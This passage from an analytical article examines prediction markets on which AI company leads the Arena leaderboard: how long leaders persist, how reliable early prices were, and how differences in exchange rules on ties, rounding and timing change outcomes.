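The previous month's winner won again in 12 of 14 cases. The longer the wait, the worse this rule did. The last column of the next table comes from a simple model in which two companies swap the lead with the same probability c each month. The chance that the same company leads n months later is then

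(1 + (1 − 2c)^n) / 2

Two changes in 14 months give a c of 1/7.

| Months ahead | Same company won | Share | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 10 of 13 | 77% | 76% |
| 3 | 8 of 12 | 67% | 68% |
| 6 | 2 of 9 | 22% | 57% |

The 22% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the release of Opus 4.6 accounts for six of the seven misses. Google's run in the table lasted six months, so Anthropic won six months after each month that Google led. Google's return in October accounts for the seventh miss. The share would be higher if the record began earlier and Google was already ahead then.

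The simple model is hardly more reliable, because two changes of leader in 14 months are consistent with a monthly probability of a change anywhere from 2% to 43%. Across that range, the chance that the same company leads six months later is between 50% and 90%. On Epoch's index, the same company was ahead 180 days later 63% of the time.

A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that this month's leader will lead next month, but should be much less sure about who will lead in six months. Google's November contract stood at 97.25 cents on 24 November. A Google win would make the one-month count 13 of 15 and the six-month count 2 of 10.

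### Prices set months ahead

Judging whether traders overpriced leaders requires prices from before the result, not just a count of winners, and only a handful of those prices are on record.

| Date of price | Question | Favourite and price | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Best model, end of March 2026 | Google, 74 | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | Best model, end of June 2026 | Google, 65 | Anthropic |
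| 16 January 2026 | First to 1500 | Google, 66 | Anthropic |
| 24 March 2026 | Best model, end of March | Anthropic, 97 | Anthropic |
| 24 March 2026 | Best model, end of June | Anthropic, 57 | Anthropic |
| Mid-June 2026 | Best model, end of June | Anthropic, 90 | Anthropic |
| 13 October 2026 | Best model, end of October | Google, 70 | Google |

The December prices are from Kubinec's article *Prediction markets* in the newsletter The Deep View, and the March prices are from PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). The mid-June price is from Struct, and the October price is from 吳. In at least the first six rows, the favourite also led on Arena.

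All three favourites with less than a month to go won. Of the four with longer to go, only one did, although their average price was 65.5 cents. The other three lost because of a single surprise, Opus 4.6, which traders in December and January didn't foresee. These results therefore aren't strong evidence that traders overprice the leader. Even if the four questions had been independent and the prices exactly right, one or none of the favourites would have won about 12% of the time.

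The prices also need rescaling before being compared with results. On 24 March, the four main prices for the end of June were 56.7 cents for Anthropic, 28.0 for OpenAI, 26.5 for Google and 5.2 for xAI. These add up to 116.4, so Anthropic's rescaled probability was about 49%. The three-month share in the monthly record is 67%, so traders may have underpriced the leader that day.

Traders gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an 89.3% chance of coming out by 30 June, and PredictMarketCap thought this partly explained OpenAI's high price. If OpenAI could win only with GPT-5.5, that price implied about a 27% chance that the model would lead once it was out. GPT-5.5 came out in time, with Arena listing it on 27 April, but OpenAI won none of the next six monthly markets. In November, OpenAI had no model in the top 15 of the default text leaderboard.

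Excitement after a release also raised earlier prices. Kubinec describes Kalshi's question on the best model at the end of 2025, which opened in November 2024 with OpenAI as the favourite. In March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI rose to 35% for two weeks, passing OpenAI and Google, then fell back. The price of a Chinese model taking first place went above 40% after DeepSeek released R1, but was about 2% by December. Google went above 91% after Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, and Google won.

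These cases suggest that a new release can raise a company's price too far when the deadline is many months away, but three examples from one article can't show how often this happens. Traders reacted less when Meta released its Muse Wonder models in October 2026. 吳 reports that Meta's price rose only from about 1.5 to 3.5 cents, and in November its best model was still 15 points behind Google's.

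The largest test of the leader's price is still open. On 14 June, Anthropic was trading at 67 cents, Google at 15 and OpenAI at 11 in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* That market was ten days old and had seen only $11,618 of trading, so a few people may have set these prices. In March, PredictMarketCap had reported a lower price for Anthropic, 48 cents, on Kalshi's year-end question. Google has taken the lead since 14 June, and Anthropic needs to regain it by noon on 31 December.

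DeFi Rate's list of monthly markets avoids the bias towards memorable upsets because it includes every month, but it has no early prices. A fair test would record the leader's price in every monthly market at fixed times before the close, such as 30, 90 and 180 days. Because the same releases affect overlapping markets, the test should count changes of leader rather than contracts, and there have been two such changes so far.

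### How the rules change the answer

Kalshi and Polymarket appear to run the same monthly question, but in 3 of the 15 months none of Kalshi's listed models won. On Polymarket, Anthropic won in July and September 2026 and Google won in October, each time with a model that Kalshi hadn't listed.

A leader is also less likely to keep winning when the market is on a named model rather than a company. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the winning company won again the next month 9 times out of 10, and the winning model 7 times out of 10. In the two months that account for the difference, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and one version of Opus 4.6 overtook another.

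Suppose Google has a 95% chance of leading at the end of a month, and Carbon has a 75% chance of being its top model if it does. A company contract on Google is worth 95 cents, and a contract on Carbon is worth 71, so two exchanges can list these different prices and both be right. The contracts on all of Google's listed models would also add up to less than 95 cents, because the company could take the lead with a model that isn't on the list.

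The exchanges also check the leaderboard at different times, Kalshi at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon. The leader is very unlikely to change in those two hours, but Arena sometimes adds strong models on the last day of a month, as it did with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, the day the September market settled. Anthropic still won on Polymarket, so Argon either appeared after noon or wasn't yet in first place.

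Ties matter more on Arena than in a sport, because its rankings depend on whether models' scores can be told apart. On 5 December 2025, Google's score was 1491 and xAI's was 1481, each with a margin of error of 7 points, so their ranges overlapped and both could have been first. Anthropic's score was 1471, with a margin of 8. Its range overlapped with xAI's but not Google's, so it could rank no higher than second.

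Kalshi uses this best possible rank, under which Google and xAI would have tied for first. It breaks ties by Arena score, then by number of votes, and finally by release date, with the earlier model winning. Polymarket breaks ties in rank by unrounded score and then by alphabetical order. If two models tied on both rank and score, a new one from Anthropic could therefore lose to an older one from Google on Kalshi but beat it on Polymarket.

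Rounding could decide the race to 1550. Struct lists a contract on the first leaderboard score of Google's next Gemini model, and its rules use only the displayed score, not any unrounded data. The rules for the 1550 market don't mention rounding, so if a model had 1549.6 points and the leaderboard displayed 1550, traders would probably argue over whether it had reached the threshold.

The 1550 question uses Arena's overall text score. According to Polymarket's page, Opus 4.7 already had 1550 in Arena's coding category in May, which didn't count. For its market on LiveBench coding scores, Kalshi ignores any revision of the table made after the deadline, 商傳媒 reports. The rules for 1550 don't cover what would happen if Arena recalculated an earlier score and moved a model over the threshold. Arena has changed its methods several times, including on 13 January 2026, three days before the 1500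 prices in the first table, when it warned that models with few votes could see larger changes in their scores.

The closing date on a contract's listing page can be wrong. Struct lists 31 December 2025 as the end date of the 1500 contracts, including the one on "none", but the rules printed below that date run to 30 June 2026. A forecaster who used the listed date in a decay formula would have concluded in January 2026 that the race was over.
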